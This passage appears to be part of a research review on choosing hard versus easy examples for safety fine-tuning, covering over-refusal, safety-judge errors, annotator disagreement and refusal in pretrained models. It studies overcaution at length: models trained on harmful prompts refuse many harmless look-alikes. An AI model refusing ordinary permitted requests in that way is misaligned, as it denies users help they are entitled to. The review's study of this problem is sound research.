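Training on harmful prompts alone led to almost blanket refusal of prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The 8B model also refused about a third of ordinary harmless prompts. When Gupta and colleagues trained it on ordinary harmless prompts instead, its refusal rate on the jailbreak-like prompts rose only to 32.4%, so most of the increase came from the harmful prompts. The difficulty of the harmful prompts mattered little, since training on a random half of them increased refusals nearly as much as training on the hardest half.

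Difficulty mattered more once the training data included harmless look-alikes. The 8B model trained on the hardest half gave about 3 fewer unsafe answers per 100 harmful prompts than the one trained on the random half, but it refused 19 more of every 100 look-alikes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage an unsafe answer does and how often users send each kind of prompt. Gupta and colleagues describe mixing in look-alikes as "strictly better" than training on harmful prompts alone, but it raised the attack success rate in every case. Mixing is therefore also a trade-off, although a favourable one for most purposes.

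A developer who wants fewer unsafe answers could also keep the random half and add fewer look-alikes. Training on the hardest half would show better judgement only if the resulting model gave fewer unsafe answers at the same over-refusal rate. Gupta and colleagues tried just one ratio of harmful to harmless prompts, so they can't compare this directly, but their figures allow a rough estimate. A straight line between the two random-half results for the 8B model gives an attack success rate of about 6.0% at an over-refusal rate of 49%, compared with 5.1% for the hardest half. The same calculation for the 3B model gives 4.7%, compared with 3.4%. On this estimate, about a third of the hardest half's advantage remains, and the rest comes from refusing more. The remaining advantage would be smaller if the true relationship curves below the line.

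Gupta and colleagues suggest that the hardest prompts push the model towards refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak, while a broader selection teaches finer distinctions. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Without look-alikes in the training data, the random half did not consistently produce less over-refusal.

### The smaller model and other limits

The 3B model was less safe than the 8B model before training and refused more after it. When it trained on harmful prompts alone, the hardest half gave no advantage, probably because either half brought the attack success rate close to zero. When the training data also included harmless look-alikes, the hardest half led by 3.4 points, similar to the 8B model's 2.8, but the 3B model still refused more than 50% of the look-alikes whichever half it trained on. A smaller model may be less able to learn to tell harmful prompts from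 look-alikes.

A difference of 3 points is also weak evidence because training the 3B model on ordinary harmless prompts, with no safety examples, cut its attack success rate by more than that, from 20.1% to 11.8%. Gupta and colleagues ran each experiment with one random seed and give no margins of error. On the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, the 8B model's attack success rate was 3.2% before training, 2.9% after training on the hardest half and look-alikes, and 4.4% after training on the random half and look-alikes, so the advantage of the hardest half was only 1.5 points. The last two figures contradict the paper's claim that mixed training keeps the attack success rate well below the starting model's on all three safety tests.

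Both models belong to the Llama 3 family, so the results may not apply to other model families. Gupta and colleagues also decided to report results at half of the pool after seeing the distribution of harmful rates. They justify this cut-off by saying that 76% of the easier half drew at most 3 harmful answers out of 64, but the counts in their appendix imply 62%. Choosing a cut-off from that distribution is less worrying than choosing it from the test results, but a different cut-off could still change the balance between safety and over-refusal.

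### Keeping the prompts that are hardest to refuse

López-Ávila and colleagues provide a second, less direct comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B on two versions of a dataset, one that left out the political prompts the model had failed to refuse when instructed to, and one that kept those prompts and paired them with borrowed refusals. Both versions also included about 5,000 harmless prompts with answers from *SafeChain*.

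After four passes through the data, the model refused 15.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts when trained without the difficult prompts and 25.2% when trained with them. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced the *SafeChain* answers with ones that Qwen3-8B had written itself, over-refusal fell to 5.2% without the difficult prompts and 4.4% with them. The answers to the harmless prompts therefore mattered more than whether the difficult prompts stayed in. The original gap of 10 points may be partly chance, since changing only the random seed moved XSTest over-refusal by as much as 8 points in other runs. The borrowed refusals may also have contributed, since they do not mention what the user asked for.

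### Why refusal spreads to harmless prompts

Over-refusal is common even when training examples aren't selected for difficulty. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B handled more than 90% of harmful prompts safely after ordinary safety fine-tuning, but their refusal rate on harmless prompts that seemed toxic rose above 20%. A smaller Qwen model's probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

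The amount of safety data also matters. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) used DPO with increasing numbers of unsafe prompts. With 50,000 training examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused up to 35% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that seem toxic, and up to 70% of those in its hardest subset. A fair test of difficulty must therefore hold the number of examples constant, as Gupta and colleagues do.

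Harmful prompts also contain harmless language, and a model can learn to associate all of it with refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this by removing the harm from training prompts and keeping the rest. They changed a request to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents into a request to access the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. Before safety training, a Llama 3 model that other developers had modified to refuse less rejected 3.63% of the rewritten prompts. After training on the harmful prompts alone, it refused all the rewritten ones. It still refused 71.37% when ordinary instructions carried 80% of the weight in the loss. It refused looser paraphrases less often, down to 45.38% for the least similar, which suggests that the model is most likely to refuse harmless prompts that closely resemble the training data.

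*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) offers a gradient-based explanation for over-refusal. In three models, between 82% and 89% of the gradient energy from harmful prompts lay in a limited set of directions, the "refusal subspace". Updates along these directions can also push a model towards refusing harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The paper estimates that this effect outweighed the other effects of training for 70% to 84% of the over-refused prompts it tested. However, its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual changes (0.24 to 0.37), and shared gradients may not be the only cause. If the explanation is right, difficult prompts could cause more over-refusal simply because they produce larger updates, but the paper did not compare prompts by difficulty.

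The wording of the reference responses also strongly affects how often a model refuses harmless prompts. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts, and varied only the responses to the harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of the harmless XSTest prompts when those training responses opened with a stock refusal and then explained the danger. It answered 71% when they gave only the explanation, and 80% when the explanation named the specific action requested.

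Removing the stock refusal made the model only slightly less safe. It complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench either way, while its compliance on another set, MaliciousInstruct, rose from 2% to 6%. Replacing the refusal with "Thank you for asking!" gave 44% on XSTest, so much of the damage seems to come from starting every response to a harmful prompt in the same way. The prompts were the same in every case, so their difficulty cannot explain these differences.

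This makes studies that use one fixed refusal, as DataRx does in its comparison of easy and hard prompts, harder to interpret, because the fixed refusal may itself encourage the model to refuse on superficial grounds. Any such effect varies in size. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, a model trained on fixed refusals refused 76.0% of the unsafe XSTest prompts but only 9.2% of the harmless ones. Gupta and colleagues used whatever safe answers the model had given as reference responses. Many of these were probably stock refusals, but the paper does not report how many.

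A reference response need not be a refusal. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares refusal training with training for the most helpful safe answer, using two models that differ only in their safety training. For the parcel prompt, such an answer might explain how to return a misdelivered parcel. A difficult example with such a response could correct an unsafe answer without teaching the model to refuse.

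### Building and labelling borderline harmless prompts

People can write the harmless look-alikes that reduce over-refusal so much. For *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open 65-billion-parameter model, annotators started from attack prompts and wrote 33,893 safe questions with similar words or structure, such as how to kill a Python process.

Language models can reduce the cost of writing difficult examples. *SSP-Bench* (2026) gives a model examples from existing benchmarks and Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics, and has it write short, natural questions that a safety-trained model might wrongly refuse. The instructions discourage phrases such as "for my thesis", because real users seldom explain why they are asking. Omitting the purpose makes the questions realistic but also more ambiguous, since the answers may have both innocent and harmful uses.

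Xue and colleagues label a rewritten prompt harmless if GPT-4o answers it, and rewrite it again if GPT-4o refuses. This check can accept harmful requests that GPT-4o fails to refuse and reject harmless ones that it refuses wrongly. For the harmless part of the training data, they compared 248 of these prompts, which resemble harmful requests, with about 22,000 general instructions. The modified Llama 3 model refused 95.75% of the school mathematics questions in GSM8K when trained with the general instructions, but 0.99% when trained with the 248 prompts. Refusals of everyday prompts from Koala, a dialogue dataset, fell from 57.22% to 21.11%, still well above the 5% measured before safety training. The attack success rate on SorryBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 1.36% to 7.95%.

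Developers also have to decide how many look-alikes to include. In their experiment, Gupta and colleagues use equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and every harmless prompt is a look-alike. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) also uses equal numbers, but takes only 10% of the harmless prompts from OR-Bench. Most of the rest are general instructions.

Their filter may leave out the harmless look-alikes that the model most needs to train on. They sampled four answers to each prompt and kept the prompt if the model helped at least once. The 8B model refused 17.5% of the time overall. If it had been equally likely to refuse every prompt, almost none would have drawn four refusals, but about 9% did. Its refusals were therefore concentrated on particular prompts, and the filter removed those the model refused all four times. This may be one reason over-refusal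 remained high after mixed training.

López-Ávila and colleagues build look-alikes in matched pairs. A generator writes two prompts on the same subject, a harmless one asking for facts and a harmful one asking for persuasion or propaganda. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks for an argument that its enforcement was malicious. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data cut the refusal rate for harmless prompts in new pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%, while the rate for harmful prompts in those pairs fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%.

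This is better evidence of improved judgement than a lower attack success rate, because the model separated the two kinds of prompt far more clearly after training. But the same method generated the training and test pairs, so the model may have learned to recognise how the generator phrases each kind. The labels also follow one particular refusal policy. Many developers would let a model write a one-sided argument about refugee policy, so they would class a refusal as an over-refusal where López-Ávila and colleagues count it as correct.

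## What a difficulty score measures

A developer who labels a harmful prompt "easy" usually assumes that the sampled answer is typical of the model, that the judge labelled it correctly, that a safe answer is a refusal, and that there is only one right answer. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the prompt can end up in the wrong group for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned.

### How many answers a label needs

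Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to the parcel prompt 5% of the time. A single answer will be safe 95% of the time, and five answers will all be safe 77% of the time. A sample of 64 answers has a 96% chance of including at least one harmful answer. A developer who samples one answer to each of 1,000 such prompts will call about 50 hard and 950 easy, although all 1,000 are equally difficult.

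DataRx also relies on one native response per prompt. A developer can make that response repeatable by always taking the model's most probable next token, but a prompt on which the model fails in four out of ten random attempts may then look safe every time.

Even 64 answers per prompt give only a rough estimate of how often a model answers harmfully. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, the harder half of the prompts starts at 6 harmful answers out of 64. A prompt with a true rate of 5% gets at least 6 about 10% of the time, and a prompt with a true rate of 15% gets fewer than 6 about 7% of the time. So 64 answers reliably reveal large differences in difficulty, but the order of prompts near the cut-off is mostly due to chance. This precision took 320,000 answers from each model for 5,000 prompts, and three judges had to label every answer.

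### False alarms

Sampling more answers also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a prompt that draws 64 safe answers has a 47% chance of at least one false flag. A majority vote of three such judges lowers that chance to about 2% if their errors are independent, because at least two judges must wrongly flag the same answer, which happens about three times in 10,000. Gupta and colleagues use a majority vote of three classifiers, WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3.

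Most published error rates for safety classifiers are well above 1%. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that Llama Guard 3, which Zhang and colleagues also used to evaluate DataRx, flagged 12% of safe answers and missed 4% of unsafe ones. The classifier that comes with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, flagged 22% of safe answers and missed 12% of unsafe ones. In *AnchorRep* (2026), a HarmBench classifier flagged 28% of refusals as harmful.

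Answers to disguised prompts are harder to judge. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tested several groups of judges and chose the one with the best balance of errors. The chosen group still flagged 37.9% of safe answers and passed 16.4% of hazardous ones.

The lowest false-alarm rate comes from *MUSE* (2026), where WildGuard raised 2 false alarms in 1,175 answers to direct requests, measured against another AI judge rather than people. Even at that rate, a prompt that never draws a harmful answer would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm in 64 answers.

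A judge with a high error rate can still rank prompts correctly. Let $h$ be a prompt's true harmful rate, $f$ the share of safe answers that the judge flags and $m$ the share of harmful answers that it misses. The expected measured rate is

$$h(1-m) + (1-h)f$$

At the error rates given above for Llama Guard 3, prompts with true harmful rates of 0%, 5% and 50% would have measured rates of 12%, 16% and 54%. All three measured rates are too high, but they put the prompts in the right order. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* similarly treats its judges as reliable enough to compare systems but not to give precise rates.

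This works only if $f$ and $m$ are the same for every prompt, and there is good evidence that they aren't. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that process audio, compared an AI judge's labels with human labels for 500 answers. The judge flagged 43 of the 314 answers that people considered safe. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then gave harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative. If a model always answers the parcel prompt this way, the judge may flag many of the 64 answers, and the prompt will look difficult no matter how many more answers the developer samples.

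How often judges miss unsafe answers also depends on the prompt. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on Chinese answers to adversarial prompts. No judge both caught the most unsafe answers and raised the fewest false alarms. All seven missed more unsafe answers when the prompts used acrostics, so such prompts would tend to look easier than they are.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how badly false alarms can distort results. People checked 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and rated 5,205 of them (78%) harmless. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but its counts and its description of the scores agree with each other.) Some of these answers came from an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per prompt. When nearly all answers are safe, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real failures.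 This can also happen on a smaller scale when a developer samples 64 answers to an easy prompt.

Changing the judge can change which prompts count as difficult. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard labelled 62 of a model's 400 answers unsafe, but a second judge, based on DeepSeek, labelled 26 of those 62 safe. The two judges agreed on 90% of the 400 answers, mainly because most were clearly safe.

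### Majority votes and shared errors

The 2% estimate for three judges assumes that they make mistakes independently. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that they often do not. The study gave judges 300 answer pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, and compared their choices with the dataset's labels. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.60. The judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

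To estimate how much independent evidence $n$ judges provide, Hossain and colleagues use

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For the three frontier models, this gives the equivalent of 1.37 independent judges. They also tested ten judges built from five smaller open models, each with two different prompts. Those errors had a correlation of 0.27, so the ten judges were worth about three independent ones.

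Correlations of this size would undo much of the benefit of a majority vote. If each judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe answers, the probability that two given judges both flag the same safe answer is $f^2 + \rho f(1-f)$. When $f$ is 1%, this is 0.28% for a correlation of 0.27 and 0.60% for a correlation of 0.60, and a majority of three is wrong at least that often. The chance of at least one false flag in 64 safe answers then rises from 2%, the figure for independent errors, to at least 16% or 32%, depending on the correlation. These figures are only illustrative, because Hossain and colleagues' judges chose between two answers and were wrong much more often than 1% of the time.

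Other work suggests correlated errors among judges are widespread. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on natural language inference, which asks whether one statement follows from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time on the main dataset. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer, so replacing weak judges with better ones may not make their errors more independent.

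Majority votes can still agree well with people. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority of five AI judges matched the consensus of three people on 92.2% of 500 answers. That level of agreement may be good enough to compare two models, but not to decide whether the only answer flagged out of 64 was a real failure.

In the easier half of Gupta and colleagues' pool of prompts for the 8B model, 39% of the prompts, or about 466, had exactly one answer flagged as harmful. Another 2,607 prompts drew no flags. If the majority had wrongly flagged 0.28% of safe answers, false alarms alone could account for all of the single-flag prompts, though many of the flags may be correct. Such false alarms would rarely push a prompt into the hardest half, but the random half would contain about 230 of the single-flag prompts, or a fifth of its total. The experiment may therefore partly compare hard prompts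 with prompts that the model never failed on, which its design was meant to exclude.

### Safe answers that are not refusals

A judge labels an answer as safe or unsafe, but DataRx measures how closely the answer's hidden states resemble those of a refusal. An answer can be safe without being a refusal. The table gives three examples from Zhang and colleagues that show why this matters, with the refusal scores of the reference and native responses. The difference between the two scores determines the ranking.

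| Prompt | Reference response | Native response | Reference score | Native score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| How to deface Mt. Rushmore | Refuses | Warns that this is wrong and illegal | 0.1402 | −0.1000 | 0.2403 |
| How to rob the Louvre | Refuses | Refuses | 0.1480 | 0.1716 | −0.0236 |
| How to slip an insect into someone's food | Starts to suggest how to serve insects to a friend who likes them | Refuses | −0.1079 | 0.1635 | −0.2714 |

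DataRx ranks the Mt. Rushmore prompt among the top examples, which marks it as especially useful for training. Yet the native response calls the question thought-provoking, then says that defacing the monument is "not a good idea and is actually illegal". Zhang and colleagues write that the response contains harmful suggestions, but the version they print breaks off before any appear. The native response in the other top-ranked example also starts with disapproval, advising against insulting someone's appearance, although the paper prints the Mt. Rushmore prompt above it, apparently by mistake.

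Such a response probably scores low because the anchor examples are all either refusals or compliant answers. None discusses the request without helping, and a response that does may resemble a compliant answer in length, tone or vocabulary. Training on these examples could therefore teach a model to replace a sensible warning with a flat refusal. When Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of safety data, safer models generally also refused more of the harmless prompts in XSTest. This is consistent with the concern, although other features of the safety data could have the same effect.

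The two low-ranked examples in the table have little in common. On the Louvre prompt, the model already refuses, and the reference response is another refusal in slightly different words. DataRx is designed to leave out examples like this. On the insect prompt, the model also refuses, but the reference response complies with the request, so training on it would make the model less safe.

The low ranks of both examples are useful to a developer who keeps only the top of the list. But the insect example ranks well below the Louvre example, so reading a low score as mastery would imply that the model had learned the insect example better. Comparisons between the top and bottom of the ranking have the same problem, because the bottom contains bad references as well as easy prompts. Zhang and colleagues say they select only from harmful requests paired with refusals, so the insect example also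 suggests that bad references can survive this selection.

Yang and colleagues judge each response together with its prompt, which avoids equating safety with refusal. A refusal and a safe redirection both count as safe, even if the request is plainly harmful. A third label, "disputed", covers answers that are ambiguous or that annotators can't agree on. In an ordinary easy-or-hard split, these answers would have to go into one group or the other.

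### Examples without one right answer

Preference pairs raise a similar problem, because people may disagree with the label about which answer is better. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) used a separate reward model to score the pairs in five public datasets. In four of them, the chosen answer scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. In the other pairs, the label may be wrong, the reward model may be wrong, or both answers may be reasonable. Gao and colleagues' label-swapping test, described earlier, has the same limit, because reversing a label helps only if the other answer is clearly better.

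*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why annotators disagree, using two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. It counts a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2.

They then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. For example, some people want a short answer about whether to give a gold or silver necklace, while others want a list of things to consider. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, so the exact shares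 are uncertain, but errors were clearly not the main cause in either dataset.

Some disagreements concerned safety. When a prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer said there were none and the other listed some. Safety played a part in 16% of the disagreements in MultiPref, and in 20%, both answers were refusals. A pair of refusals can therefore be difficult because people disagree about how a model should refuse, even if the model has no trouble refusing.

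In *Diverging Preferences*, pairs that annotators disagreed about had larger reward gaps on average than pairs they agreed were tied, so a developer could not reliably find contested pairs by looking for close scores. One reward model, trained on the average ratings in HelpSteer2, gave an average gap of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better answer and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The average gap was 1.22 when annotators disagreed and 1.34 when they disagreed strongly. Many contested pairs would therefore look fairly easy. Keeping only pairs with large gaps may remove close calls but leave in many pairs where the label reflects the taste of the particular annotators who judged them.

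The researchers found that a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer was considerably more accurate at telling pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. But this model needs each annotator's separate judgements, which developers often discard. The public version of HelpSteer2 also leaves out the examples with the most disagreement.

Another approach measures difficulty by how much annotators disagree. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) did this for pairs of summaries. In one pair, two similar summaries of a question about a road trip received 11 votes each. In another, all 22 votes went to the same summary. Vote splits identify which comparisons are close, but not why. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates random variation between annotators from systematic differences, which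 can come from an unclear task or from the annotators' backgrounds and preferences. Collecting more votes averages out the random variation but doesn't remove the systematic differences.

People also disagree about whether individual answers are safe. For *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), two people labelled 300 answers to prompts in Bengali. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.586, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they chose among four grades of harm instead of two labels, kappa fell to 0.286. AI judges disagree too. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), they are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A harmful rate of 50% on a request for financial advice might therefore mean that the model gives bad advice half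 the time, or that its advice is always borderline and the judges label it inconsistently.

### Comparing the measures

Studies that favour hard examples mostly measure success differently from studies that favour easy ones. DataRx and Gupta and colleagues count unsafe answers to harmful prompts, so a model can do well by refusing. Gao, Xiao and their colleagues mainly ask a judge which of two answers to a general instruction is better, and a needless refusal would usually lose. The studies therefore generally can't show whether hard examples would also improve chat quality or whether easy ones would also make a model safer. However, Qi and colleagues found some benefit from difficult pairs on a chat benchmark, and *REAL* found some from easy pairs on harmlessness data.

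The difficulty score and the test also tend to use the same definition of a good answer. DataRx ranks examples by refusal scores, and its test counts every refusal of a harmful request as a success. Xiao and colleagues rank prompts by reward and then test which answers a judge prefers. In both cases, a good result shows that the score helps with that kind of test, but not that it measures difficulty in general.

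Some researchers ask a language model how hard each prompt is. Djuhera and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which rated most prompts "medium" or "hard". They dropped the "very easy" prompts and also filtered by prompt quality, reward and subject. The resulting dataset was 30% smaller than the best existing one and gave better average results on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following. Because they combined several filters, the gain is weak evidence that the difficulty rating helped. None of the benchmarks tests refusals of harmful requests.

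The table compares the main measures by what each observes, what it requires and what a developer could mistake for difficulty.

| Measure | What it observes | What it needs | What it can confuse with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One native response, as in DataRx's first experiment | Whether one answer is unsafe | One answer per prompt and a judge | Chance; an error by the judge |
| Five safe answers out of five, as in *SafeChain* | Whether any of five answers is unsafe | Five answers per prompt and a judge | False alarms; weaknesses of the model that wrote the answers |
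| Harmful rate, as in Gupta and colleagues | Share of answers that judges label harmful | Many answers per prompt and several judges | Errors that the judges share; borderline answers |
| DataRx score | How much more the reference resembles a refusal than the native response does | One answer per prompt, anchor examples and access to hidden states | Safe answers that are not refusals; an unusually clear reference |
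| Average reward, as in Xiao and colleagues | Mean score of ten answers | Ten answers per prompt and a reward model | Subjects or styles that the reward model scores low |
| Validation loss, as in Gao and colleagues | How strongly models trained on other pairs contradict the label | Six trained models | Wrong labels; unusual but reasonable preferences |
| Implicit reward gap, as in Qi and colleagues | How far preference training separated the two answers | A trained model and its earlier checkpoint | Wrong labels; nearly identical answers |
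| Rating gap, as in Pang and colleagues | Difference between the two answers' ratings | Ratings from people or a judge | Two equally good answers; noise in the ratings |
| Similarity of answers, as in *REAL* | How alike the two answers' hidden states are | A model, but no labels | Shared wording or style |
| Annotator agreement, as in Gooding and Mansoor | How evenly the votes split | Several annotators per pair | Differences in taste or values; unclear prompts |
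| Difficulty rating, as in Djuhera and colleagues | How hard a prompt seems to another model | A language model to rate prompts | Long or technical wording |

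## Whether an easy example shows an internalised behaviour

Even if a developer knows for certain that a model refused the parcel prompt, it is unclear how much the developer can learn about the model from the refusal. Zhang and colleagues write that examples on prompts the model already refuses "mainly reinforce existing behaviors". They observe that the model answered safely before this training and infer that it had already acquired the behaviour.

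A refusal on an easy example may not show an internalised behaviour, because different causes can produce the same refusal. The model may be cautious about any request to deceive someone, or it may react only to the word "reseal". A pretrained model may be continuing a transcript in which a polite assistant would probably decline. Of these, only the general caution is likely to carry over to other prompts and survive later training.

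### Four checks

To be useful, "internalised" has to mean something a developer can test. A workable definition is a behaviour that the model keeps across repeated samples, rewordings, new contexts and further training. That suggests three checks on behaviour, and a fourth can help to explain their results:

- Sample many answers to the same prompt, since a single safe answer may be luck.
- Reword the request, or move it to a new setting. A model that won't explain how to reseal the parcel should also refuse to order the glue when it has a shopping tool.
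- Fine-tune the model on something else and ask again.
- Compare hidden states before and after safety training, to find out what produces the refusal.

A model can answer an example safely at first and harmfully after further fine-tuning, as happened with the vulnerable examples that Chen and colleagues found, described earlier.

### Refusals before any safety training

The best argument for inferring an internalised behaviour from an easy example is that some pretrained models refuse harmful requests before any safety training. For those models, an easy example might show a tendency they already had.

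Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested three pretrained models and then fine-tuned each on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts from BeaverTails. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on two sets of harmful prompts, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and the percentage of refusals on the harmless XSTest prompts. Their version of StrongREJECT mixes direct and disguised requests, while the WildJailbreak prompts are all adversarial.

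| Model | Stage | Unsafe, StrongREJECT | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Refusals, harmless XSTest |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pretrained | 65.5 | 55.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | 34.3 | 47.8 | 59.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Pretrained | 72.1 | 59.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Fine-tuned | 31.0 | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Pretrained | 33.3 | 51.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 7.4 | 35.3 | 62.4 |

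The pretrained Qwen model avoided an unsafe answer on two thirds of the StrongREJECT prompts, and the other two pretrained models on about a third. A test that samples one answer would label all of those prompts easy. But many of these answers may not be refusals, because pretrained models often repeat the question or invent further ones, and a safety judge would usually rate such text safe. The XSTest figures are a better guide to real refusals, because Nguyen and colleagues counted stock refusal phrases in the answers. By that count, the pretrained Qwen model clearly writes refusals, even to prompts it should answer, while the pretrained Gemma model almost never refuses harmless prompts.

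In 2024, researchers asked whether pretrained and chat models refuse by the same internal mechanism. They used the refusal direction, which is the average hidden state on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to a model's hidden states tends to make the model refuse, and removing it tends to prevent refusals. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the direction found in the chat model also controlled refusals in the pretrained model, so chat training may have strengthened an existing mechanism.

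LLaMA 1 7B was the exception. The pretrained model refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and when the researchers steered it towards refusal it often claimed not to understand the request. The refusal direction carried over less well between the pretrained and chat versions, and removing it didn't stop the pretrained model from refusing.

This exception bears on a dispute about whether the models learned to refuse from chatbot text in their pretraining data. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining data may include chatbot conversations full of refusals. Refusals learned from these conversations would be a by-product of other developers' safety training. Google also filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and the later Qwen2 models were trained on instruction data and text from earlier Qwen models. Meta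 trained LLaMA 1 on text from before ChatGPT, so chatbot text cannot explain its refusals. It could have learned them from human writing, since people often write "Sorry, I can't help with that" to one another. But LLaMA 1's refusals resemble a chat model's less than the other models' refusals do, which fits the idea that chatbot text shaped the others. LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model, which could explain the same difference.

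Pretraining text can make a model safer. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding regular reflections on safety to the pretraining data cut the attack success rate on one test from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in a variant, before any fine-tuning. By contrast, Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found little refusal in the pretrained checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, a small model with public checkpoints from each stage of training. A working refusal direction had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Whether refusal comes before safety training therefore depends on the model and its data.

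A broader comparison, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), examined pretrained and post-trained versions of several models. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was nearly the same in both versions, but the refusal direction was different. The post-trained model's refusal direction worked in the pretrained model, whereas the pretrained model's had little effect in the post-trained one. The pretrained models could apparently turn the right internal signal into a refusal, but the signal the post-trained models used was largely new.

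Nguyen and colleagues found that the training method also affects the refusal direction. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written safety reasoning, and a form of preference training. Each method moved the direction away from the pretrained model's, and the three resulting directions differed from one another. Two models can therefore refuse the same prompt through different internal computations, and the prompt would be labelled "easy" for both.

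### A style the pretrained model already has

The idea that safety training mostly brings out what is already in the model is part of a wider claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. The hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with people. They had obtained a good assistant by fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples.

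In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) compared the pretrained Llama 2 7B with its chat version. The chat model answered 1,000 questions, and at each token they checked how highly the pretrained model ranked the chat model's choice, given the preceding text. It was the pretrained model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank". They also got good answers from pretrained models without changing any weights, using a method called URIAL that puts a system prompt and as few as three example conversations before the question.

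This is good evidence that facts in the answers came from pretraining, but weaker evidence about refusal. Words such as "sorry" and "cannot" were among those that shifted most often. Whether a model refuses or helps may depend on one such word, which barely affects an average over a whole answer. The pretrained model was also given the chat model's text up to each point, and once an answer begins "I cannot", even a model with no tendency to refuse can predict much of the rest. URIAL has a similar limit, because one of its example conversations shows the assistant refusing to help torture a friend, so a pretrained model that refuses when given that example has followed a demonstration.

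Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested the hypothesis further. They gave pretrained Llama 2 and Mistral models example conversations and hints about the content of the answer. The resulting answers were as similar to the aligned models' answers as those were to each other. But the questions were open-ended, such as why parrots can talk, and the study did not test refusals.

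Part of the dispute comes from a vague definition. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaces it with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that uses a given model to reach a target level of performance on a task. Pretrained models could perform strongly in mathematics, translation and instruction following, but often only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough. If refusal works the same way, a pretrained model may be able to refuse well but still need a lot of extra information to do it reliably. An occasional refusal would then be weak evidence of how much more training the model needs.

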